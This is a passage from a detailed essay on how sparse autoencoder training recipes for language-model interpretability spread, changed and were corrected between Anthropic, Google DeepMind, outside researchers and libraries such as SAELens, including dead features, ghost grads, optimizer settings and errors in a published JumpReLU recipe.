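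Published results might have helped readers choose which of a dozen possible fixes to try first. More detailed instructions would not have helped in these cases, since the instructions were already there. A plot of dead features with and without the geometric median would have made the choice easier than its place on the list did.

Bloom's post is also the only one that reports both an earlier and a later training time. The group had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens. About a week later, it trained one with 25,000 features on 300 million tokens in 3 hours, with similar main scores. Half the features and 30% of the tokens require roughly 15% of the computation, and 3 hours is 15% of 20, so the time saved came from using fewer features and tokens, not from faster training.

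Bloom credited this to three pieces of shared advice: Anthropic's ghost grads, learning-rate warm-up and the geometric median. But his version of ghost grads contained a bug, and he later concluded that using fewer features had itself reduced the share of dead ones. He could have made that change without anyone's advice. So better disclosure probably accounts for some of the 17 hours, but not necessarily all of them.

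### Comparisons that Anthropic could have shared

In December 2023, Conmy published one of the missing comparisons. He trained several SAEs with about 131,000 features, resetting dead features with random weights in some and with a version of Anthropic's procedure in the others. The SAEs with random resets had slightly lower L0 but recovered much less of the loss. Anthropic had already run some version of this experiment. Publishing a single plot of the results would have spared Conmy from repeating it, and might have persuaded Nanda to use Anthropic's more complicated procedure from the start.

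Several people also spent time searching for a workable sparsity penalty. Nanda's first few SAEs failed with almost every feature dead, because his penalty was too strong. Marks and Mueller had the same problem with the wider of their two sets of SAEs, which they trained with three times the penalty of the narrower set. Only 12% to 23% of the wider set's features were alive, depending on the layer, compared with 59% to almost 100% in the narrower set. In five of the six layers, the wide SAE had fewer live features than the narrow one, despite having four times as many features in total. In the third layer, for example, the wide SAE had about 3,900 live features and the narrow one about 4,800.

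Marks and Mueller blamed the penalty, and they were probably right, but Anthropic's recipe may have contributed. In April 2024, Anthropic wrote that its 2023 set-up had often produced many dead or nearly identical features when the number of features was large. Saying so in the original appendix would have warned outsiders against blaming every failure on their own mistakes, though they would still have had to find the right penalty for their model.

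The wide set scored worse on the usual metrics. It recovered 72% to 95% of the loss, compared with 87% to 98% for the narrow set. But when Marks and Mueller looked at the features, they thought the wide set's were more interpretable, though they found it hard to tell. They suspected that the narrow set's "deceptively good-looking statistics" came from features that fired constantly and meant nothing. Bricken and colleagues had warned that there was no trustworthy metric, but researchers evidently need some experience with bad SAEs to recognize when good scores are misleading.

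Conmy's post included code, training logs and unpolished plots. He admitted that he had stopped many runs early, and said he was "publishing the blog post messily rather than not at all". A reader called the post long overdue and estimated that advice with detailed results and code was "something like 10x more useful" than the usual way of reporting such things. The number is only an impression, but the 2023 appendix lacked the detailed results and code that the reader was praising. The post took Conmy little work to write because he had done the experiments a month earlier for his own purposes.

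### Two groups add a warm-up

Learning-rate warm-up may be the best example of an unpublished trick that newcomers had to rediscover. Marks and Mueller added it to stop Adam from killing features early in training. Conmy added it at about the same time, marking it "Not in Anthropic's paper!" in his ranking. He started at a tenth of the normal learning rate, raised it over 1,000 steps, and repeated this after every resampling. In his runs, warm-up raised the loss recovered at both sizes he tried, but it mattered less than the choice of resampling method.

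The two additions seem to have been made separately, but the researchers were in contact. Marks and Mueller thank Conmy in the same post for a different suggestion, and Conmy asked in the comments whether they also lowered the learning rate after resampling. They had not originally, but Marks replied that their code now did so because of Conmy's write-up.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the published record whether it used learning-rate warm-up in 2023, and so whether these groups were rediscovering anything. The closest evidence is Anthropic's recipe of April 2024, which raises the sparsity penalty from zero over the first 5% of training and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. The recipe doesn't mention learning-rate warm-up, and it probably would have if Anthropic had used it, since it describes the other two schedules in such detail. Fewer than 1% of the features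 died, so Anthropic apparently managed without warm-up in 2024. This doesn't show that it also did so in 2023, when the learning rate, according to Conmy, was 20 times the 2024 default of 0.00005. Adam can do much less damage at the start of training with the smaller steps used in 2024.

Anthropic may also have needed warm-up less in 2023 than the outsiders did. A feature that dies in the first few steps stays dead until the first resampling. In Anthropic's million-step run, the first resampling came after 25,000 steps, or 2.5% of training. For Marks and Mueller it came after 30%, and in one of Conmy's 60,000-step runs after a third. A feature that died early was therefore dead for a much larger share of the outsiders' runs. If this is why they needed warm-up, they were adapting the recipe to shorter runs, and Anthropic had not withheld anything.

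### Fitting the recipe to other models and smaller machines

Anthropic had shuffled all its activations at once, but outsiders couldn't store enough data to do the same. Nanda wanted 2 billion activation vectors of 2,048 numbers each, which would take up about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number. He instead kept a smaller buffer of activations, shuffled it, drew training batches from it, and refilled it whenever it was half empty. The other three accounts describe similar buffers and credit Nanda's version.

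Anthropic's researchers had privately told Nanda to avoid putting many tokens from one passage in the same batch. The appendix also says to mix tokens from different passages, so this advice was already public. Nanda gives the buffer's size as 1.5 million passages of 128 tokens each, which would take almost 800 gigabytes. This is probably a slip, and he may have meant 1.5 million tokens, which would take about 6 gigabytes.

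Models with several layers raised a problem that Anthropic's one-layer study could not have covered. Activations often grow from one layer to the next. If they double in size, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same penalty strength has half the effect relative to the error. Bloom used one penalty strength throughout GPT-2, and L0 rose from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth. Another researcher, Georg Lang, suggested to him that growing activations explained the rise.

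It is correct for the usual form of the loss. But a later comment on Bloom's post pointed out that his code divided the squared error by the variance of the activations. With that division, doubling the activations doubles the penalty but leaves the error term unchanged, so sparsity should get stronger in later layers. The cause of the rising L0 therefore remained unclear. Whatever the cause, an article about a one-layer model could not have given Bloom the right penalty for the tenth layer of GPT-2. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe dealt with such differences by rescaling the activations.

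Short runs also change which learning rate is best. Conmy tried lower rates and got SAEs that were less sparse but no better at reconstruction, so he settled on 0.0012. He had stopped these runs early and had little confidence in the choice. Anthropic had recommended lower rates, but only with enough training steps, so the two findings are compatible. Someone who can train for only 60,000 steps has to find a suitable rate by experiment, even with a complete record of what worked in million-step runs.

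### Findings that were new

Some of the work that looks like repetition produced better evidence than the original. Bricken and colleagues cited three features for base64 text to justify separate encoder and decoder weights. Nanda compared the two sets of weights for every ordinary feature in his SAE and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. He also found that about 4% of features consisted mostly of a single neuron, and another 4% of a handful of neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons, which surprised him because he had expected the SAE to pick out single neurons or small groups.

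He also noticed a likely inefficiency in the original design. GELU-1L has 2,048 neurons, but they feed into the rest of the model through only 512 dimensions. Three quarters of the directions an SAE can represent in the neurons therefore have no effect on the model's behaviour. An SAE trained on the 512 outputs would be a quarter of the size. The same argument applies to Anthropic's model, whose 512 neurons feed into 128 dimensions. Nanda thought of this too late for his own SAEs, but Marks and Mueller trained theirs on outputs.

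Under their post, a commenter asked what would happen to the narrower set without its constantly firing features. Marks predicted that one SAE's loss recovered would drop to around 72% if he deleted enough of them to bring L0 below 40. He then removed 2,041 features, a quarter of the total, and got 77.9%, slightly better than the 76.5% for the wide SAE at the same layer. He suggested that training with a weak penalty and deleting the most frequent features afterwards might work better, and invited others to try it.

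Conmy's result on shuffling is the hardest to interpret, because it goes against Anthropic's advice. He turned off shuffling in three runs, expecting much worse SAEs, but the resulting SAEs did slightly better on L0 and loss recovered than the best ones he had trained with shuffling. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 tokens comes from only about 32 passages of 128 tokens each, whereas shuffling draws the batch from a buffer of about 4,000 passages.

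Conmy checked that his test data was separate from his training data, found no explanation for his result, and did not recommend that anyone stop shuffling. His result is uncertain because his test set was small, the runs without shuffling were among his shorter ones, and an early result on another model was ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues had linked dead features to taking too many tokens from each passage. Dead features also become more common with longer training, so a short run might miss the harm. Anthropic had published no figures on shuffling, so nobody could tell whether Conmy had contradicted its results or tested something different.

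Several of these findings came from things going wrong. Nanda was able to discover that his rare features all shared one encoder direction because he had thousands of them to compare. He might have had far fewer if he had followed Anthropic's resampling procedure. Other researchers checking Bloom's figures found that his SAEs worked much less well on passages longer than the 128 tokens he had used for training. Conmy had also used 128 tokens, and said that the setting had "accidentally stuck from early testing". Full disclosure by Anthropic would not have led to any of these discoveries, and a perfect recipe might have prevented the first.

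### People missing from the record

We can't tell from these four accounts how much effort the field repeated. Nobody logged the hours they spent on tuning, and the work is hard to sort into categories, since the same failed run can be avoidable, specific to a new model and informative all at once. We also have no baseline, because no group tried the same replication with Anthropic's code and a full set of ablation results.

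The authors were also unusually well connected. Nanda had discussed the work with Anthropic's team before its release. He and Conmy were mentoring Bloom in a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Marks and Mueller received comments from Conmy. A student with no such contacts may have needed much longer to find out about details such as warm-up, or have given up and written nothing. But someone who followed the appendix exactly and had no trouble would also have had little reason to write a post about it.

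On the Alignment Forum, a self-described junior researcher recalled starting a replication of *Towards Monosemanticity* expecting the features to be highly interpretable. The researcher used interpretability as the final test of whether the replication had worked. When a feature made no sense, the researcher blamed badly chosen settings, a bug, or the limits of SAEs as a method.

The same researcher later came up with another explanation, in which the SAE is working perfectly. In a one-layer model, a feature with activation $a$ adds roughly $a\,l_1$ to the model's score for one possible next word and $a\,l_2$ to its score for another. The odds of the second word against the first are then proportional to

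$$e^{a(l_2 - l_1)},$$

which can only rise or only fall as $a$ grows. Some concepts don't behave like this. As a day gets warmer, "pleasant" gains on "unpleasant" and then, in real heat, loses ground again. A one-layer model can't represent that pattern with a single feature for temperature. It has to use several, and each may look puzzling on its own even if the SAE has recovered it exactly.

The researcher described the evidence for this as weak, and it doesn't show how often real features are hard to interpret for this reason. But it adds another possibility to a list that was already too long for a beginner to check. Anthropic's feature browser offered some help. Readers could look at random features from the main SAE and see how many made sense, but they couldn't use it to find out what had gone wrong in their own runs.

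## How quickly posts were corrected, and who followed the corrections

When Bloom released his GPT-2 SAEs in February 2024, he credited part of his progress to ghost grads, which Anthropic had recommended a month earlier. A month after Bloom's release, Anthropic reported that ghost grads no longer helped. Outsiders who relied on Anthropic's advice that spring were using a training recipe that changed with almost every update.

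### Advice given and withdrawn, January to March 2024

In January, Anthropic presented ghost grads as an improvement on resampling. The method adds a loss term that pushes dead features to fire and to represent whatever the live features fail to reconstruct. Anthropic reported that the method left very few dead features, often none, and that the SAEs did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live features.

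Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute needed to train an SAE, but Anthropic thought this was often worthwhile, because more than half the features in very large SAEs could die even with resampling. For example, if 60% of the features in an SAE of 100,000 are dead, an SAE with 40,000 features and ghost grads would have as many live features and use 80% as much compute, even at twice the compute per feature.

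In February, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its code had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so ghost grads had acted on all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also explained how confident it was in the method, which had helped a lot on one-layer models but little in early experiments on larger ones. The January note had also described SAEs for models with billions of parameters, so readers could easily have assumed that ghost grads worked there too.

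The February note also listed other changes that had helped, including setting Adam's $\beta_1$ to zero. This makes Adam take its direction from the new gradient alone, whereas at 0.9 each step uses a running average of 90% the old average and 10% the new gradient. One plausible reason this matters for SAEs is that a rare feature gets a useful gradient only from the few batches in which it fires. With $\beta_1$ at 0.9, Adam keeps using those old gradients to move the feature's weights for a dozen or more steps afterwards.

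In March, Anthropic wrote that it had since made other changes, including bug fixes, and no longer saw meaningful improvements from several of its earlier suggestions, among them ghost grads, the $\beta_1$ setting and pruning. It planned to publish the new changes "once we've vetted them further", and readers did not learn what they were until the April note.

Anthropic reported only that the suggestions did not improve its new set-up, which nobody outside the company had. It still thought they had improved its old one, so someone still using the 2023 recipe in March had no clear reason to change $\beta_1$ back.

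### The April recipe

In April, Anthropic stopped fixing the length of each feature's decoder direction at one and instead included that length in the penalty, as it later did for its sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet.

All offsets start at zero. The decoder directions start random, all with the same length, usually about 0.1, and each feature's encoder weights start as a copy of its decoder direction. The SAE no longer subtracts an offset before encoding, which removes the mechanism that Anthropic had blamed in February for the shared encoder direction Nanda found. By default, training takes 200,000 steps with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activation vectors, a penalty strength of 5 and a learning rate of 0.00005. Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost grads, and set $\beta_1$ to 0.9.

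Over a year, its published advice on two parts of the recipe changed as follows:

| Anthropic's note | Treatment of dead features | Adam's $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Ghost grads instead of resampling | No advice |
| February 2024 | Ghost grads, with doubts about larger models | 0 |
| March 2024 | Ghost grads no longer help | 0 no longer helps |
| April 2024 | None needed | 0.9 |
| January 2025 | A very small extra penalty on features that do not fire | 0.9 |

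The April note includes results for nine SAEs trained on small language models. Each had 131,072 features, as many as the largest SAE in the 2023 article, but was trained on about 819 million activation vectors, a tenth as many as that SAE. The table gives L0, then loss recovered, for each.

| Activations | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, neurons | 99.6; 98.3% | 38.7; 96.4% | 20.1; 91.4% |
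| Four-layer model, neurons | 264.0; 96.8% | 69.9; 92.9% | 26.5; 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to) | 81.6; 95.7% | 33.2; 90.4% | 8.7; 83.9% |

These figures show anyone copying the recipe what a successful run looks like at three penalty strengths. Anthropic rescaled the activations so that a given $\lambda$ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes, but at the default of 5, L0 still ranges from 33 to 70. Some of that range may reflect real differences between the models, since a four-layer model could represent more in its neurons than a one-layer model. Either way, a newcomer still has to try several values of $\lambda$.

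The results don't include a count of dead features, so readers couldn't use them to check Anthropic's claim that the new recipe left fewer than 1% of features dead.

### Google DeepMind's replication

On 19 April 2024, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported the team's own tests of the January and February advice. It found that ghost grads generally did worse than resampling in models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters, though they did better than no treatment for dead features.

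The team also found a likely cause. Ghost grads scales the combined output of all the dead features to a fixed size, so each dead feature receives a larger update when there are fewer of them. The last few dead features in a wide SAE can therefore receive updates that are orders of magnitude too large. DeepMind's fix counteracts this by multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of features that are dead. With 5,000 dead features out of 10,000, the fix halves the extra loss, and with ten, it reduces the extra loss to a thousandth.

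This may also explain why Anthropic's bug had helped. Treating every feature as dead spreads the push over all of them, so each truly dead feature gets a gentler push. In DeepMind's tests, the original version kept improving as the team extended this treatment from zero to 100,000 steps, while the corrected version hardly changed. Anthropic had published a result in February that it didn't understand, and within about two months another lab had a good explanation. The same exchange would have been unlikely in a journal, because Anthropic would probably have fixed the bug before submission and never mentioned it.

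DeepMind made zero its default for $\beta_1$ a month after Anthropic had changed its view. The team cited the March note but kept zero because, in its own tests, zero usually helped and never hurt. This was a sensible choice for a group with a different training set-up.

Newcomers still had conflicting defaults from two leading labs and little help in choosing between them. DeepMind compared $\beta_1$ values of zero and 0.99, calling 0.99 the default, while Anthropic's April recipe used 0.9, the usual default in most software. DeepMind also found that dropping the subtraction before encoding made results slightly worse with $\beta_1$ at 0.99 but made little difference with $\beta_1$ at zero. Anthropic dropped the subtraction and kept $\beta_1$ high, apparently without trouble. Settings that work together in one recipe may not work when someone copies them individually into another.

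### Dead features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In April, Anthropic reported a low share of dead features and said it had scaled SAEs to "single digit millions" of features "without issues" on models of various sizes. This quickly encouraged people. In a LessWrong comment from early May or before, Conmy of Google DeepMind doubted that feature death was still a major issue. He cited an Anthropic update and his team's own SAEs for Gemma-7B, which had little feature death at every site but one.

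On 21 May, Templeton and colleagues published these figures for Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Features in the SAE | Dead | Approximate number alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic used much the same definition of a dead feature both times: one that did not fire over ten million samples or tokens. The two reports don't strictly contradict each other, because Sonnet is much larger than the models in the April results, and an SAE with 34 million features is well outside the range Anthropic had described. But the SAE with 4 million features is within that range, and a third of its features were dead, which most people would consider an issue.

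The change of model could explain part of the difference, as it did for GPT-2 and AlphaFold3. Even on different layers of one model, Simon and colleagues found death rates from under 20% to over 80% with the same settings. They also derived a formula for the share of features that are dead at the start of training in an SAE like Anthropic's,

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\gamma$ compares the size of the average activation with how much activations vary between tokens, and $C$ depends on how many tokens the researcher checks. The number of features does not appear in it. All three Sonnet SAEs were trained on the same layer, so on this account they should have started with about the same share of dead features. The rise from 2% to 65% must come from something else, such as the size of the SAE, the length of training or the learning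 rate, any of which could affect how many features die or recover along the way.

Part of the rise may also come from how Anthropic counted. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so ten million tokens produced at most 3 billion activations. That is an average of at most about 2,900 per feature in the smallest SAE but only 90 in the largest. A feature that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing at all in a sample of that size, and a larger SAE probably has more features that rare. Templeton and colleagues nevertheless treated the dead features as a problem that better training might reduce.

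Anthropic did warn in the April note that the reconstruction error at the start of training grew with the number of features, and that this might cause trouble in very large SAEs. A careful reader would have weighed this against the 1% figure. But Anthropic has never added a banner about the Sonnet results to the note, even though Templeton and colleagues send readers there for the details of their method. Those readers will find that resampling is unnecessary because almost no features die, which was not true of two of the three Sonnet SAEs.

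### Testing other groups' designs

By the summer of 2024, outside researchers had proposed several new SAE designs that scored better than the standard one on L0 and reconstruction. Anthropic wasn't sure whether these designs had better features, because some of them optimise L0 more directly and might score well for that reason alone. In August, it compared six designs, including its own tanh penalty, on a medium-sized model, using SAEs with about 260,000 features.

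Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model, to test how interpretable the features were. In one test, Claude received the texts that most strongly activated each of two features and predicted which feature a new text would activate. In another, it received two sentences that differed in a single concept and predicted which one activated a given feature. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on either test.

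The new designs did better than the standard SAE, but their results were too close for Anthropic to rank them. Anthropic also said that it had not tried to reproduce the other groups' set-ups exactly, but had added the main change from each paper to its own settings, which it had developed for the standard design. This probably put the new designs at a disadvantage, so their better results are fairly convincing. The small differences among them are weak evidence of which is best, since one design may simply have suited Anthropic's settings better.

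The choice of tests is a weaker point. Anthropic had many possible measures and kept those that improved when the training loss of standard SAEs fell, because it strongly expected lower loss to mean better features. If that expectation is wrong, the tests are flawed in the same way.

The August note also reversed February's negative result on the tanh penalty. Uninterpretable features that fired too often were no longer a problem. Anthropic guessed that the April recipe had fixed this, but had not run ablations to check. The February page doesn't mention the reversal. Its section on tanh still ends with the judgment that the approach "no longer seems promising", although Anthropic added banners to the sections on ghost grads and on other improvements, pointing to the March note.

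### Where the old advice survived

Banners help people who open the original page, but many researchers take their methods from other papers or from code. Ghost grads stayed in use this way for well over a year after it was withdrawn. In December 2024, *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) described ghost grads as a method introduced to improve on resampling. It was introduced that way in January, but the paper leaves out what Anthropic and DeepMind had since reported. A year later, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) used ghost grads in SAEs for a model of chemical structures and still cited the January note.

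Other late users had better grounds for using ghost grads. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested a modified version and found that it gave fewer dead features and better scores than training without it. This agrees with DeepMind's earlier finding that ghost grads were better than no treatment. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) used DeepMind's corrected version, so at least one group knew of the correction as well as the original advice.

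The $\beta_1$ setting spread by way of DeepMind. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) set it to zero, citing a DeepMind paper, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used zero more than two years after Anthropic had stopped seeing any benefit. Judging by DeepMind's tests, this probably did no harm. But someone who copies the number from a paper can't tell from it that the setting began as one item in an informal list, or that its first proponents gave it up within weeks.

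Following every correction wouldn't necessarily have led to better SAEs either. In June 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* introduced an extra loss, which it described as similar to ghost grads. The loss typically uses only 512 dead features at a time, has a small fixed weight, and adds about 10% to the compute instead of doubling it. In 2026, *Size Doesn't Matter* reported that every major public recipe its authors knew of included this loss or an equivalent, although Anthropic's April 2024 recipe had neither. When they trained standard SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model without the loss, 61% to 83% of the features died, depending on the layer, while their main runs, which included it, had almost no dead features. A reader who ignored the March note and kept trying to improve ghost grads would have been closer to later practice than one who concluded in April that dead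 features needed no treatment.

The fast exchange of early 2024 therefore worked well for people who could treat each note as evidence about one team's set-up. They learned of a bug within about a month, saw a second lab's tests within three, and could run their own. It worked less well for people who wanted to know what to do, such as whether to set $\beta_1$ to zero. They had to read Anthropic's notes from February, March and April and DeepMind's post, then decide which lab's set-up was more like their own.

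A survey can do some of this work once for all readers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) has an appendix on training SAEs that reports the later findings against ghost grads and lists both values of $\beta_1$. It omits Anthropic's explanation that the choice no longer mattered in its new set-up, so readers learn that the labs differ but not why.

In 2025, the developers of SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, went further. In its sixth version, they removed ghost grads and several other old options because best practices had "changed rapidly" and the many options were daunting to new users. The library now always uses the starting decoder weights and penalty from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. The developers' example configuration also uses that recipe's penalty strength, learning rate and batch size, but it still subtracts the decoder's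 offset before encoding, a step Anthropic had dropped in the recipe.

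## Whether a written recipe is enough without code

SAELens provides a working training program that people can use without reading any of Anthropic's notes. Anyone working from the notes alone must turn prose and formulas into a program, and any mistake in writing or reading the notes ends up in the training run. Anthropic's January 2025 note is a good test of how much this matters, because Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues wrote it as a starting point for outside groups and gave values for nearly every setting, but published no code with it.

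### The January 2025 recipe

The recipe covers SAEs and crosscoders, which are SAE variants that can read from or reconstruct several layers at once. It uses JumpReLU, an activation function that Google DeepMind adopted for SAEs in 2024. The encoder computes a pre-activation for each feature, and JumpReLU sets it to 0 unless it exceeds a positive threshold learned separately for that feature. With a threshold of 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 0.6 stays 0.6, so the SAE can drop weak activations without shrinking strong ones.

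The loss adds two penalties to the squared error:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh(4 f_i d_i) + \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - p_i)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a feature's activation, $p_i$ its pre-activation, $\theta_i$ its threshold and $d_i$ the length of its decoder direction. The tanh curve flattens so quickly that any feature contributing 0.5 or more adds nearly the full $\lambda_S$ to the loss. Training therefore keeps such a feature active only if it lowers the squared error by more than about $\lambda_S$. The other penalty, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, raises the pre-activations of inactive features towards their thresholds. Its strength $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003, because it acts on nearly every feature for every input.

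Thresholds are awkward to train because a small change in one usually changes nothing, which leaves no gradient to follow. Like DeepMind, Anthropic used an approximate gradient that counts only pre-activations inside a window around the threshold. Anthropic's window is 2 wide, so for a threshold of 0.1 it runs from −0.9 to 1.1. Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic also used this gradient to adjust the SAE's other weights.

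The encoder starts as a scaled copy of the decoder, with offsets that make roughly 10,000 features fire on each input. Anthropic thought these offsets were important for avoiding dead features.

### Slips that produce no error message

Anthropic first printed the range for the decoder's random starting weights as ±1/n, where n is the number of dimensions in the activation, and later corrected it to ±1/√n. For n = 4,096, the original range is 64 times too small, ±0.00024 instead of ±0.0156. Each decoder direction would start with a length of about 0.009 instead of the 0.58 that the corrected range gives at any model size. The encoder weights would also be 64 times too small, so a signal passing through both layers would come out 4,096 times too weak.

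The program would still run with the wrong range. At Anthropic's default learning rate, Adam can move each weight by about 0.0002 per step, so the weights could reach their proper size in about 80 steps. By then, the first gradients would probably have replaced much of the random variation meant to keep the features distinct. Anthropic didn't date the correction or publish a comparison of the two ranges. Someone who copied the recipe early in 2025 would have to reread the page to learn of the mistake, and still couldn't tell whether their SAE was worth retraining.

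Other errors remain in the text. The dimensions given for the decoder's weights don't match the number of features, but a programmer would find this within minutes because the multiplication fails. The error in the pre-act loss is more dangerous. Anthropic printed the formula with the activation $f_i$ where it must have meant the pre-activation $p_i$. For a silent feature with a pre-activation of −0.5, a threshold of 0.1 and a decoder direction of length one, the intended penalty is 0.6 before multiplying by $\lambda_P$, and it falls to 0.5 if the pre-activation rises to −0.4. The printed penalty is 0.1 in both cases, because a silent feature's activation is always zero, so it gives the encoder no gradient to revive the feature. A careful reader can spot the mistake from the name of the loss, but a program copied from the formula would run without raising an error.

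The starting threshold is ambiguous. Anthropic defines $t$ as the logarithm of the threshold and then starts $t$ at 0.1, which makes the threshold 1.105. If Anthropic meant that the threshold itself starts at 0.1, then 1.105 is about 11 times too high.

Anthropic also explains how to convert a trained SAE so that every decoder direction has length one, but the conversion omits the thresholds. Suppose a feature has a decoder direction of length 0.5, a threshold of 0.1 and a pre-activation of 0.15, so it fires. The conversion halves the pre-activation to 0.075. Unless the threshold is also halved, the feature stops firing and the converted SAE makes different predictions.

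Anthropic also gives two values for $\lambda_S$, "around 10" and a default of 20. After Anthropic's scaling, an activation's average squared length is about n, the number of dimensions. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, a strong feature must therefore explain about 0.4% of that squared length to outweigh its sparsity penalty at 10, and about 0.9% at 20. Anthropic may have used both values in different runs.

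Published code would have settled each of these questions, because a program can run only one version of a formula at a time. Code can be wrong too, as Anthropic's implementation of ghost grads was, but people who run it at least have the same bug as the original experiments.

### How the recipe reached other researchers

The note had little visible effect for months. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post online by early October 2025, says the community "basically shrugged and ignored it" because it had no sample code, benchmarks or theoretical justification. The writer refers to a paper by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso as "our paper", so one of them presumably wrote the post. Chanin is more likely, since the post announces an addition to Bloom and Chanin's *SAELens* (2024), which he helps maintain.

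The post also gives reasons unrelated to how Anthropic wrote the note. Most people preferred BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations in each batch. The researcher sets the average L0 directly, so there is no sparsity penalty to tune. The main libraries also already contained DeepMind's version of JumpReLU, which the writer had found very hard to train. L0 barely moved for the first billion tokens, a decent SAE took about 2 billion, and the method never worked on toy models. The availability of code for DeepMind's version may therefore have put people off JumpReLU altogether.

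With Anthropic's version, the writer could change L0 by changing the penalty strength, and training needed far fewer tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*. They built artificial activations from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average. The SAE's L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. They then trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on 1 billion tokens at one layer of Gemma-2-2B and tested how well a simple classifier could detect concepts from 16 features. The two designs did about equally well at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. The researchers suspect this is because JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each feature.

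These results show that a capable outsider could build the method from Anthropic's prose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso print the pre-act loss with pre-activations, so they evidently corrected that slip. But the post's complaint about DeepMind's version rests on the writer's experience, not on a side-by-side test. The researchers also didn't test the parts of Anthropic's recipe separately, so readers don't know whether the tanh penalty, the pre-act loss or the wide window made it easier to train.

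Their own paper has slips of the same kind. It gives the batch size for the toy experiments as 500 in one place and 1,024 in another. Training used 15 million samples, and one experiment ran for 30,000 steps, which is consistent only with a batch size of 500. In the paper, the features' firing probabilities also fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05. For 50 features, that gives an average of 9.9 active features instead of 11, unless the procedure for making features fire together raises the rates. But the researchers released their code, so readers can check it.

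### What libraries and trained SAEs provide

The other main library is dictionary_learning, which Marks and Mueller first released in 2023. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* describes a later version with eight tested SAE designs, each in a single file of about 350 lines. Training six SAEs with 16,000 features each on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B costs about $1.20. The library also includes reproducible baselines, which are probably its most useful part for newcomers. Someone who reruns a baseline and gets a much worse score knows the fault is in their own set-up, which people working from Anthropic's 2023 appendix could rarely be sure of.

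Training an SAE for every layer of a larger model is still expensive, so many researchers download trained ones. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope because this cost was keeping such research mostly inside industry. The suite contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features for Google's Gemma 2 models, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma Scope*, links to a tutorial that implements JumpReLU training in two common programming frameworks.

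In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor to Gemma Scope for studying problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of these SAEs differ only in their random seed, so outsiders can check whether a feature reappears under a different seed without training another SAE.

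Trained SAEs save people the work of tuning, but they are a poor substitute for the recipe. McDougall and colleagues describe their training only where it differs from the first Gemma Scope, so readers need both reports. They mention only in passing that they used Matryoshka training, in which smaller groups of features nested inside the SAE must each reconstruct the activation on their own. The report doesn't give the sizes of these groups, and nobody can simply read them off the finished weights. The sizes matter because, according to SAELens' training guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, very narrow inner groups make features more likely to mix concepts.

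### When a default becomes the recipe

Most users keep most of a library's default settings, so its developers' choices can have more influence than any paper. AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder*, another library, follows *Towards Monosemanticity* by default and includes a tool for resampling dead features, so its users can start from the 2023 recipe without knowing that Anthropic stopped resampling in 2024.

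Default settings also change between versions of a library. SAELens version 6, which piwheels' release list *sae-lens* dates to 14 July 2025, widened the default JumpReLU window from 0.001 to 0.05 and raised the default starting threshold tenfold. Two people who both report using "the default settings" may therefore have trained quite different SAEs, and readers can't tell unless both give the version number.

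The window, for example, can't be reused without knowing how the activations were scaled. DeepMind uses a window of 0.001 with activations scaled to a length of about 1, while Anthropic scales them to a length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For a model with 2,304 dimensions, Anthropic's activations are about 48 times as long, so DeepMind's window corresponds to about 0.05 on Anthropic's scale. The SAELens guide's example for DeepMind's method uses Anthropic's scaling with a window of 0.01, about a fifth of the equivalent value.

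This comparison is rough because the size of the SAE's weights also matters. But a window that is too narrow gives the thresholds little to learn from, which may partly explain why people find DeepMind's version so slow. The SAELens guide recommends at least 2 billion tokens for it, and a wider window if L0 doesn't fall. The post on Anthropic's method doesn't give the window for its failed runs, so readers can't check this explanation. Another library, from the Kempner Institute, also has a default of 0.001 and refers users to the original paper.

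In the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of DeepMind's researchers doubted the number, suspecting that a single window was too narrow for some features and too wide for others. A user who sees only the default in a library would not know about this doubt.

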